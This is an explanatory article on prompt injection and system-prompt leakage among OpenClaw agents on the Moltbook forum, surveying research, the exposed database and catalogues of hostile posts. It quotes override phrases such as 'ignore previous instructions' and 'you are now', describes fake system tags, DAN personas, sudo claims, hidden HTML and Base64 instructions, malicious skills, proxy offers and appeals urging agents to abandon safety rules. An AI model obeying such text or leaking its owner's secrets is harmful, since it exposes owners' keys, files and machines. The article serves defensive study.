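# Prompt injection and system-prompt leakage between AI agents that read each other's posts

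## Agents, their instructions and the forum called Moltbook

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write text. Since January 2026, large numbers of agents have been reading and answering one another's posts, above all on Moltbook, an internet forum created for them. A post can contain instructions, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They use the term system-prompt leakage when an agent's reply reveals the private instructions its owner wrote for it. Both problems are older than Moltbook, but the forum exposes thousands of agents, many with access to their owners' files and accounts, to text from strangers every day.

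### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it first on a vast amount of writing, then to answer questions and carry out requests. The model's context is the text it takes in to produce its next output, which can include the conversation so far, documents and records of earlier work. Last week's conversation affects today's answer only if some program has put a record of it back into the context.

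Most products put a system prompt at the start of the context, instructions that set the model's role and rules and are normally hidden from outsiders. A shop's system prompt might give the model a name, the refund policy and a list of subjects to avoid.

An agent is a model run in a loop by a surrounding program. The program tells the model which tools it can use, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending a message. When the model's output requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting a tool. The text of a web page or a forum post therefore ends up in the same context as the owner's instructions, and the model's next output can make the program delete a file or send an email.

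### OpenClaw and its configuration files

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot, and he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. The program runs on the owner's computer and sends the context to an outside model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The owner talks to it through a messaging app. By early March 2026, about 247,000 GitHub users had starred the project. Steinberger had by then announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out on August 30.

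Owners shape an OpenClaw agent by writing plain text files. OpenClaw's documentation gives each configuration file its own job:

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions |
| SOUL.md | Persona, boundaries and tone |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and general style |
| USER.md | A profile of the owner |
| TOOLS.md | The owner's notes on tools |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks to check at intervals |
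| MEMORY.md | Memories that last from one session to the next |

According to OpenClaw's page on the system prompt, the software normally puts all of these files into the context on every turn and trims the long ones. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from an academic research group, instead describes AGENTS.md as entering automatically and directing the agent to open SOUL.md and MEMORY.md on its first action. Either way, the agent's persona, its rules and some facts about its owner are in the context by the time it answers anybody.

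Owners can also install skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an agent can do. Moltbook supplies a skill with instructions for using the forum.

### The forum

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, though some researchers' collections of posts start a day earlier. He has said that he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site. Its layout copies Reddit's. Agents post in topic boards called submolts, such as m/todayilearned, comment on each other's posts, and vote them up or down, which gives the author a score called karma. Every new agent joins five default boards. People can read everything, but under the site's stated rule only agents may post. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026 for an undisclosed sum and took its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs.

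Agents use Moltbook through its API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests, rather than clicking through the site as a person would. An agent registers, receives a key that works like a password, and attaches the key to each request to read, post or vote. The agent's owner vouches for it by publishing a "claim" post on X.

Agents return to Moltbook without being asked because of the heartbeat, a scheduled task in OpenClaw. According to Bau Lab, the software wakes the agent roughly every 30 minutes and gives it the contents of HEARTBEAT.md. If the owner leaves that file empty, OpenClaw skips these calls, according to its *HEARTBEAT.md template*. Owners who join Moltbook add an entry to the file. The entry, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, instructs the agent to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook's site and follow it if at least four hours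 have passed since the last visit. These two intervals probably explain why published accounts differ, with Schlicht citing half an hour and researchers citing four hours. Agents on Moltbook therefore follow text from the internet as part of their normal routine, even when no attacker is involved. Willison worried that whoever controls the site, whether its owner or an intruder, could change the instructions page and so redirect every agent that fetches it.

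On Moltbook, agents mostly interact with agents they have not dealt with before. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced 67,836 first contacts between pairs of agents during the forum's first two weeks. In 85.9% of them, one agent commented on a new post by the other that had fewer than ten upvotes.

Far more agents have registered on Moltbook than have ever posted or commented there. On June 6, 2026, the site's counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 of them listed as human-verified. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which covers posts and comments up to October 6, found 184,909 agents that had written at least one. Together they had written 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments across 33,324 submolts. The paper puts these agents at about 12% of registered accounts, but it uses an old total of 1.5 million. They are closer to 6%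 of the June total.

About 124,000 agents were active on Moltbook in the busiest week of its launch, and the weekly number has since fallen by more than 90%. More than half of all posts date from the first two months. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) records a total of 2.36 million posts by March 29. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents were still adding around 10,000 posts a day in October, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting for the first time.

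Moltbook has had imitators, but little is known about them. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), an AI-generated news item from October, describes a site called The Collectives, which has its own boards for agents and presents itself as an improvement on Moltbook, but gives no usage figures. Nearly all published research on public agent forums concerns Moltbook.

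### Injection, leakage and jailbreaking

Prompt injection happens when a model follows instructions in text that it was supposed to treat as content. The term dates from 2022, and Willison did much to popularise it. The standard example is a translation service. A user submits a passage containing an instruction to ignore the model's directions and output some other sentence, and the model outputs that sentence. This is direct injection, because the person talking to the model supplied the text. In indirect injection, the text is in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a forum post. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent and may not know it exists. A hostile post on Moltbook is an attempt at indirect injection against any agent that reads it.

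System-prompt leakage is the disclosure of an agent's hidden instructions, or of information stored in them, to someone who was not supposed to have it. Prompt injection can cause it, as in an early case from February 2023, when a Stanford student told Microsoft's Bing Chat to disregard its earlier directions and got it to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. An agent can also disclose its instructions to someone who simply asks. An OpenClaw agent's hidden instructions include its configuration files, so a leak can expose the agent's persona and what USER.md or MEMORY.md contains about its owner. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files sit on the private machine where the agent runs, and that nobody can open them from Moltbook. Their contents reach the forum only if the agent or its owner posts them.

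Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which aims to defeat a model's safety rules, though people often confuse the two. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, when its developers trained it to refuse, has jailbroken it. Injection need not break a safety rule. Sending a document to an email address is a routine job for an agent, and it does harm only when the owner never asked for it and the address belongs to a thief. A model that refused every dangerous request could still follow an injected instruction to send the document, because the request doesn't look dangerous. An attacker can use both techniques in one message.

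### Who writes the posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about lobsters and called for the end of humanity. Observers still disagree about how much of this the agents produced unprompted. A post looks the same on the forum whether a person typed it and sent it through the API, told an agent what to post about, or wrote a persona file weeks earlier and left the agent to its schedule.

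Moltbook has never been able to rule out people posing as agents. Gal Nagli of the cloud security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Wiz also found that the 1.5 million accounts then registered belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook later added a test meant to exclude humans, but a person can pass it with a model's help.

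Li estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with 29.9% in between.

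These percentages call for some caution because Li had no accounts whose true status was known and had to exclude the 82% of authors who had posted too little. The measure can also be wrong in both directions. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score the square root of 1 − 0.5, or about 0.71, which falls in the uncertain band even though no person intervened. A person using a script on a timer would score close to 0.

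Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, after which the site reset every agent's key and owners had to reconnect by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were operating them by hand. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming without manual work. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since the reset cut off all agents.

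Li's narrower finding about the famous posts holds up better. Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, and none came from an account with clearly regular timing. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", traces to the forum's skill file, which suggests sharing something the agent helped its human with that day.

Owners' accounts suggest that they steadily steer their agents from a distance while the model composes the words, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-written" describes the posts well. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One man in the interviews had talked with his agent at length about books that influenced him ("I gave my agent a library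 card"). Another noticed that his agent kept answering the same sort of post and widened its subject from food affordability to finance. A third owner did not much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam. These owners are probably more attentive than most, since the survey went only to people whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer.

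*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, uses the term "delegated agency" for an arrangement in which people write the instructions and an automated system carries them out among other such systems. How much the person and the system each contribute to any given post remains unknown. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) still found it difficult to tell from public traces how far agents' actions on Moltbook were their own.

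The forum gives agents a post's text and an account name, neither of which shows whether a person wrote it. If a post tells an agent to install a skill or hand over a password, the agent's response depends on its model, its owner's instructions and the tools it can use, not on whether the writer was a person. 10a Labs likewise does not make its findings depend on who wrote the posts. OpenClaw can give an agent lasting access to local files and let it install outside skills and run commands on its host computer. One person's persuasive post could therefore affect many strangers' computers.

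Authorship matters much more for the replies. When an account appears to obey a hostile post, a person may be playing along, and a "system prompt" in a comment may be made up. Public threads are good evidence of what agents encounter on Moltbook but much weaker evidence of how they respond. Experiments in which researchers run the agents themselves help to show that.

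## How a post can come to act as an instruction

In Moltbook's first days, an anonymous account posted "AI Agent Security Research" in the board m/security. The post's HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display, contained an instruction for any agent that processed them to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found the post among nine days of activity on the forum. They call it a canary, a harmless test instruction meant only to show which agents obey embedded text. Its harmlessness makes it a convenient example for tracing how an agent processes a post.

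### From the heartbeat to a reply

The path starts when OpenClaw's scheduler sends the model a heartbeat message. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model receives it as an ordinary message from the user. The visit to the forum therefore has the owner's authority from the start. An owner can prevent the visit by switching the heartbeat off or limiting it to certain hours. According to OpenClaw's current *Heartbeat* documentation, owners now have to set up each recurring check themselves, so an agent whose owner never arranged visits to Moltbook will not encounter the post this way.

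If the owner did arrange them, the agent fetches a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows its steps, which include checking the feed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of the forum's instructions with an interval of 30 minutes. The interval in Willison's copy was four hours, so Moltbook seems to have shortened it. The agent's program requests the feed and receives the text of recent posts, perhaps including the canary. Moltbook could have removed the post by then, or stripped out anything a browser would not display. A filter on the owner's computer could do the same. But stripping HTML comments would not help if the same request were written in visible text.

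The post then joins the system prompt in the model's context. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's own conversation, so a stranger's post can appear a few lines below the owner's last request. The owner usually sees none of this, because OpenClaw keeps the heartbeat's messages and tool results out of the chat window. Two settings, both off by default, reduce what shares the context with the post. An isolated session starts each heartbeat without the earlier conversation, and "light context" leaves out the configuration files. The post still enters the context, but there is less private material there for a reply to reveal. However, light context also leaves out AGENTS.md, where an owner may have written a rule against obeying posts.

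Next, the model may comment on the post's visible subject, move on to another post, or output a request to post a comment containing "PINEAPPLE". At this step, only the model's training and the wording of its other instructions can prevent it from complying.

The comment appears only if the surrounding program carries out the model's request. That program is ordinary software and can enforce rules, such as requiring the owner to approve each comment or blocking some tools during heartbeats. The canary is hard to stop this way because the agent is meant to comment, and a rule that allows comments allows this one. Such rules are more effective against a post that asks the agent to run a command or send money. Xu and Chen (2026) note in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* that an agent on a long task repeatedly reads the results of its tool calls, which gives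 hostile text more chances to enter.

Finally, the agent may save a note about the visit to MEMORY.md, which would bring the note back into the context in later sessions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this step on MissClaw, their private replica of Moltbook. They planted posts with false claims, backed by a moderator's name and approving comments, and then asked the agents to save notes, using increasingly explicit requests. Without such a request, the agents never saved the false claims. They did so 27% of the time after a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, and 91% of the time after an explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md. A routine request from the owner therefore led the agents to save the false claims, and software that asked the owner to approve each new memory could have caught them. The agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw.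 The posts contained misinformation rather than instructions, so rates for injected instructions could be quite different.

### Why models mix instructions and data

Conventional software has had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and a badly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

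Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step of processing, in which a model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "reply" gets the same embedding whether it comes from SOUL.md or from a stranger's post, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to follow a sentence as an instruction or treat it as data.

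Chat software labels each part of the context with a role such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles priority over others. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions, since the model still receives one stream of text and has to learn which parts outrank which. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

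Inside the model, the style of a text seems to matter more than its label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigns to a passage. They used identical web text under different role labels, so that only the labels could account for any difference. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the label a forum post would normally carry. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. A post written like a request from an owner may therefore register as one, even when the program has labelled it correctly.

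This confusion also predicted whether agents obeyed injected commands. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send out a private file, and varied the text around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text. They conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. Recognising familiar attacks can still be effective. In an earlier test, standard injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except one, which obeyed 26% of the time. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

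Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on what such models can guarantee. Part of the proof concerns how accurately anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap therefore leaves some error, and a TV of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%. The distributions certainly overlap for single words, because "the" and "you" occur in both instructions and posts. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they also overlap at later stages of processing, where context has changed the numbers.

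The theorem rules out a guarantee that a model's decisions about refusals, tools and memory depend only on what untrusted text means, never on how its author encoded it. A model could meet this requirement and still be vulnerable to injection, for example by obeying the canary in every possible encoding. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply where software outside the model decides which tools may run and what goes into memory.

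Zverev and colleagues tried to supply the missing marker with ASIDE, a design that applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token the developer has designated as data. The word "reply" is therefore represented differently in a post than in an instruction. To measure separation, they placed a test instruction in either part of the input. A model scores well if it obeys the test instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears among the data. Across six small open models, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard design. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

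Better separation would still leave some problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by giving it a wrong value to pass to a tool. On Moltbook, the owner also wants the agent to follow heartbeat.md, a file that comes from the internet just as posts do. A rule against obeying any fetched text would break the forum's normal routine, so the agent has to follow the file but not the posts.

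### What the canary could reveal

The account that posted the canary could learn about its readers only from their public reactions.

| Reaction | What the poster could infer |
|---|---|
| A reply with "PINEAPPLE" and a username | The account probably received the hidden text and obeyed it |
| A comment on the visible subject only | The account read the post, but may never have received the hidden text |
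| A comment pointing out the hidden request | The account received the hidden text and treated it as content |
| No comment | Nothing, since the agent may not have fetched the post |

Even a "PINEAPPLE" reply does not prove that an agent obeyed the post, since a person may be playing along or another agent may be imitating an earlier public reply. Asking for the username helps a little, because an agent has to fill in its own name instead of copying a fixed phrase. Answers could come quickly, as the median post that received comments got its first one after 16 seconds, according to Zhang, Mei and colleagues. They do not report how many agents obeyed.

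A genuine reply would show that hidden text can determine what an agent writes, but not that the agent would hand over a password, since its model might refuse or its program might block the tool. The replies would still give the poster a list of accounts that appear to follow such text, which is useful to both researchers and attackers.

### Other ways in

An agent reads comments when it opens a thread, including threads under its own posts. Moltbook also has private messages. Restricting who can message the agent in its owner's chat app does not block these comments or private messages. OpenClaw's security guidance warns that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions.

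A skill can come to act as an instruction more easily than a post can, because an owner installs it for the agent to follow. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that 14 fake skills had appeared within days on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected their users' computers. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a post intended to make agents write a skill themselves, in this case for transferring cryptocurrency, though Zenity Labs did not establish whether any agent did.

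Moltbook's server also supplies heartbeat.md, the forum's skill file (skill.md), and rules.md, which sets limits on what agents do there. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some changes to these files quickly altered behaviour across the forum.

### The exposed database

At the end of January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of the agents on the forum Moltbook and post as them, without having to persuade a model. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had discovered the problem, and Wiz found it independently.

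Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service, and its web pages contained a Supabase key that any visitor could find. Such a key is normally safe to publish because separate access rules determine what each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had not set up those rules. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key gave access to the Moltbook keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media independently checked the database and confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible.

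Visitors could also change the data, which Wiz demonstrated by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice about its test. Moltbook's first repair, at 23:29 UTC on January 31, protected the agents' keys, but anyone could still edit posts until 00:44 on February 1. The last repair came at 01:00, about three hours after Wiz reported the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then, though Wiz noted that the exposure raised doubts about all the posts, votes and karma scores from that period.

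Moltbook's open database was a failure of access control. An intruder could publish under an agent's name even while the agent was switched off, so a model that never obeyed strangers would have been no protection. In a prompt injection, the forum works normally. It stores a post that its author was allowed to write, and the agent that reads the post wrongly treats the text as an instruction. Moltbook could fix the database with access rules, but no comparable setting makes a model immune to injection.

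Reports that outsiders could "take over" agents refer to their Moltbook accounts. A stolen Moltbook key allowed someone to post and send messages as an agent, but it did not give access to the files on the owner's computer. An intruder could, however, have used the exposure to put instructions in front of many agents, by rewriting a popular post or sending messages from a well-known account. To reach an owner's files through Moltbook, the intruder would still have needed the agent to read those instructions and act on them. The security company Tenable lists hostile content on the forum and impersonation with leaked keys as risks for owners who connect an agent to Moltbook.

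## The kinds of wording used on other agents

Hostile posts on Moltbook have used blunt commands, imitations of official messages, and the kind of persuasion that scammers use on people. Many combine several of these. Most published examples record the attempt but not whether any agent complied.

### Commands and imitations

The best-known wording is an open command to discard earlier instructions. Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched nine days of posts and comments for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "override", and found 5,105 matches from 1,605 agents. The writer of such a command wants to cancel the owner's rules so that the model follows whatever comes next. The command exploits a useful behavior: developers train models to let a later request replace an earlier one, because people often change their minds during a conversation. But models have also had plenty of opportunity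 to learn this phrase, and the test agents in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* mostly ignored simple injections. Some of the matches may not be attacks, since posts that warn agents about the phrase also contain it, and programmers use "override" when they discuss ordinary settings.

Other posts imitate system messages. On January 31, 2026, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 1,884 posts with the greeting "Hello all! happy to be here". *When Agents Talk* reports that the posts also contained imitation system tags and made-up API requests to upvote posts and follow accounts. The accounts were trying to gain popularity. A riskier example is the post about a cryptocurrency-transfer skill that Zenity Labs found, which put the tag "molt_instructions" and the word "CRITICAL" above its directions. Typing a tag into a post gives the text no real authority,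 since the agent's program still delivers it as forum content. However, Ye and colleagues found with probes that models infer a passage's role largely from its style, so the imitation can still work.

An author can also imitate a required procedure. One post offered a three-minute guide to registering as a "MoltGov Citizen", and the first step was to install a package. 10a Labs describes the package as malware that steals API keys and adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Agents join Moltbook by following registration steps in a skill file, so another set of steps would not look unusual.

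In persona replacement, the author tells the model that it is now someone else. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) gives "you are now" and "pretend you are" as typical openings. Many of its examples mention DAN, short for "do anything now", an unrestricted character that early ChatGPT users invented to get around the model's safety rules. On Moltbook, the aim is to replace the agent's persona in SOUL.md, along with the limits the owner attached to it. Models are vulnerable to this because they readily take on a character from a written description, which is also how owners give OpenClaw agents their personalities.

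### Pressure, gifts and questions

Some posts use urgent wording. One titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now" contained a command that would have used the reader's Moltbook key to vote. Others claim authority, with phrases such as "sudo mode" or "system administrator override". On many computers, typing "sudo" before a command runs it with an administrator's rights, but in a forum post the word has no technical effect. It helps an attacker only if the model responds as though it did. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually respond to emergencies and obey administrators, and a model cannot check who wrote a post. Zenity Labs found a related trick in a post whose author described it from the start as already popular, which encouraged agents to add their votes. Some agents replied that the author was farming karma and explained why the trick worked.

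Offers of free tools can do more damage than requests for votes. One account advertised "FREE Claude Opus 4.5 API — A gift for all AI agents!" and supplied settings for reaching the model through an unfamiliar server. If an agent adopted them, the server's operator could read every prompt it sent to the model and return altered answers. An OpenClaw agent's prompts include its system prompt and configuration files, so the operator would obtain its hidden instructions without asking for them. Another account announced a "MASTER-SKILL" and invited beta testers. Its command saved a file from an outside website in the agent's skills folder, where it would remain after the agent left Moltbook. Both offers suit an agent whose job is to help its owner, since free access saves money and a new skill adds abilities.

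A few accounts ask for secrets directly. In a post titled "My human shares API keys all the time?!", one account asked other agents to name some of their secret keys. The title makes sharing keys look normal, and the question relies on the model's training to give helpful answers and on the chance that a key is in its context. Such a request does not fit neatly into the definition of prompt injection. An owner who sends an agent to a forum wants it to answer questions there, so an agent that replies may be doing its job, and the harm comes from what it discloses.

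### Hidden text

An author can hide an instruction that uses any of these kinds of wording. The "PINEAPPLE" canary relied on the fact that a model may receive a page's source while a person sees only the displayed page. Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 87 matches for hidden instructions, from 58 agents.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a person can see an instruction and whether they can understand it. The canary was invisible in a browser, but its request was in plain English. Someone could instead post a visible request in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Few people would understand the string, though a model might. An owner who inspects the full source of a post would therefore catch the canary but could still miss the coded request.

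Researchers do not always agree on what was hidden. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) describes thehackerman's instructions as hidden inside "s" tags. In standard HTML, these tags draw a line through text but leave it readable, so human visitors may have seen the instructions, depending on how Moltbook displayed the tags.

### How researchers have sorted the posts

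Keane, then a master's student at the National College of Ireland, sorted injections mainly by their wording:

| Keane's category | What it covers | Items | Share of injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona override | Replacing the agent's identity, often with DAN | 2,742 | 65.2% |
| Commercial injection | Marketing and promotional material | 704 | 16.7% |
| Social engineering | Building rapport before giving an instruction | 325 | 7.7% |
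| Instruction injection | Direct commands placed in other content | 168 | 4.0% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of special authority | 165 | 3.9% |
| System-prompt attack | Extracting or overriding the system prompt | 117 | 2.8% |
| Do anything | Open jailbreak commands | 69 | 1.6% |

Keane's study covers 137,014 posts and comments, but these shares describe only the 4,209 injections detected in an initial collection of 47,735. The category counts add up to 4,290, or 101.9% of those injections, presumably because some fall into more than one category.

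Persona replacement's large share is due in good part to the method. Keane's program searched for keywords, which Keane calibrated by reading a sample of 500 items. A standard term like "DAN", which alone appeared 1,877 times, is easy to find this way, but a polite request in new wording might contain no keyword. A keyword search also has trouble distinguishing an attempt to use DAN from a discussion of it. One account, moltshellbroker, wrote 1,137 of the 4,209 injections, so its wording alone could shift the shares considerably.

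Keane's 2.8% for attacks on the system prompt combines attempts to extract the prompt with attempts to override it, which do not require seeing it. The figure is therefore not the share of attempts to obtain hidden instructions. It would also exclude some of those attempts, such as the free-model offer, which never mentions a system prompt.

10a Labs instead sorted malicious posts by what would happen if an agent complied. Its reviewers picked out five types, which they describe as notable patterns and not a complete list:

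- **Engagement manipulation:** false instructions to upvote, follow or repost.
- **Skill or agent-file injection:** additions or changes to an agent's skills, permissions or configuration.
- **Credential theft:** attempts to obtain API keys, by persuasion or with malicious code.
- **Proxy installation:** rerouting the agent's model traffic through an outside server.
- **Host execution:** running commands on the owner's computer without making their true purpose clear.

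Persona replacement is missing from this list, although it is the most common type in Keane's. The two results are compatible because an author could use a false persona to pursue any of the five outcomes. Urgency and false authority are missing for a similar reason. 10a Labs put them in a separate "manipulative" class, but moved a post to the "malicious" class if it also contained technical exploitation.

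Zenity Labs described examples in the order they would occur in an attack, but did not count them. An attack starts with bait, such as talk of agents becoming conscious, a promise of karma or an emotional story. In one case, an account claimed that its owner abused it and that it was publishing his cryptocurrency key in revenge. The post drew agents towards the account's other threads, which contained the injected instructions, so a reviewer who judged each post separately might pass the abuse story as harmless drama. Zenity Labs suspects that the author was targeting agents with cryptocurrency skills.

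### Where the labels fail

The label "prompt injection" can refer to very different posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues use it for "The Scoreboard is Fake", in which an account called CircuitDreamer reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included a program that exploited it by sending 50 votes at once. An agent could have run the program, but nothing in the paper's description suggests that the post tried to pass text off as an instruction from the agent's owner.

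The paper's main attack detector flagged 15,915 items and labelled 3.7% of them, about 590, as prompt injection. But the paper counts "ignore previous instructions", the standard wording of prompt injection, in a separate scan under "agent manipulation", which found 5,105 matches, almost nine times as many. The 3.7% figure therefore does not establish that injection was a minor part of the hostile material on Moltbook.

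"Social engineering" has the same problem. Keane uses it for posts that build rapport and then give an instruction, which make up 7.7% of the injections in that study. Zhang, Mei and colleagues use it for 31.9% of their attacks, including popular manifestos about autonomy. Thehackerman's posts also fit more than one category. Riegler and Gautam call them prompt injection, but their purpose matches 10a Labs' engagement manipulation. They could also count as API injection, a category used by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, because they contain API requests.

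Some labels are doubtful even within one study. 10a Labs lists the urgent request for three upvotes as credential theft, but the command in the published excerpt uses the reader's key to vote and doesn't send it to anyone else. Engagement manipulation would be a better label. The second-largest cluster in its malicious class, labelled misinformation, consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, but a false prediction need not instruct an agent to do anything. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* describes a similar fault in datasets used to test defences, which mix real injections with requests for toxic or politically biased text, many of which use no attack technique.

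Better definitions would solve only part of the problem, because the text alone does not always show whether something is an injection. Chang and colleagues give the example "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but an agent asked to summarise the document should report the sentence and not act on it. On Moltbook, one owner may want an agent only to chat, while another may have told theirs to try out new skills. Researchers who collect public posts rarely know what each owner wants. They can often recognise a malicious purpose, but they cannot tell from the post whether a particular agent would go beyond its owner's wishes by complying.

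For this reason, Chang and colleagues classify an injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it. They record nine properties, each with two possible values. One property is whether the attacker wants to modify the agent, for example by planting a rule in its memory. The request for upvotes does not modify the agent, and its effect ends with the votes. The free-model offer changes the agent's settings, so the agent would keep exposing its owner's prompts long after the post had disappeared from the feed. Both posts promote an action with a catchy title, so a classification based only on wording could easily miss this difference.

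### Appeals to freedom and selfhood

Posts about what agents are and whom they should obey are the hardest to classify. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classify one, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" by the account EnronEnjoyer, as social engineering. They say it uses the language of liberation to encourage agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Such appeals suit the character that many OpenClaw agents already have. Zenity Labs points out that OpenClaw's reference version of SOUL.md includes the line "You're becoming someone", so a post about becoming a self continues a theme from the agent's own instructions.

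An appeal of this kind becomes an injection attempt when the author attaches a command for the agent to carry out. Riegler and Gautam describe an account named after Adolf Hitler that told agents their hesitation was "trained compliance" and not their own judgement. In one comment, the account urged readers to act on their feelings before the system could talk them out of it, then supplied a command that would make the reader's agent follow the account. This argument gave the model a reason to disregard any objection to the command. The account wrote 17 of the 28 comments in which the researchers found API commands.

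"Awakening Code", as Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe it, is closer to persuasion. Its author wanted agents to abandon their safety rules, which is the usual aim of a jailbreak, but they mention no particular task. Other posts only discuss whether agents have experiences or deserve more freedom. This is ordinary conversation, even when it is strange or disagreeable, and many owners set up their agents to take part in it. About 29% of the posts in the nine-day collection used words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy", so such words alone would be a poor sign of hostile intent.

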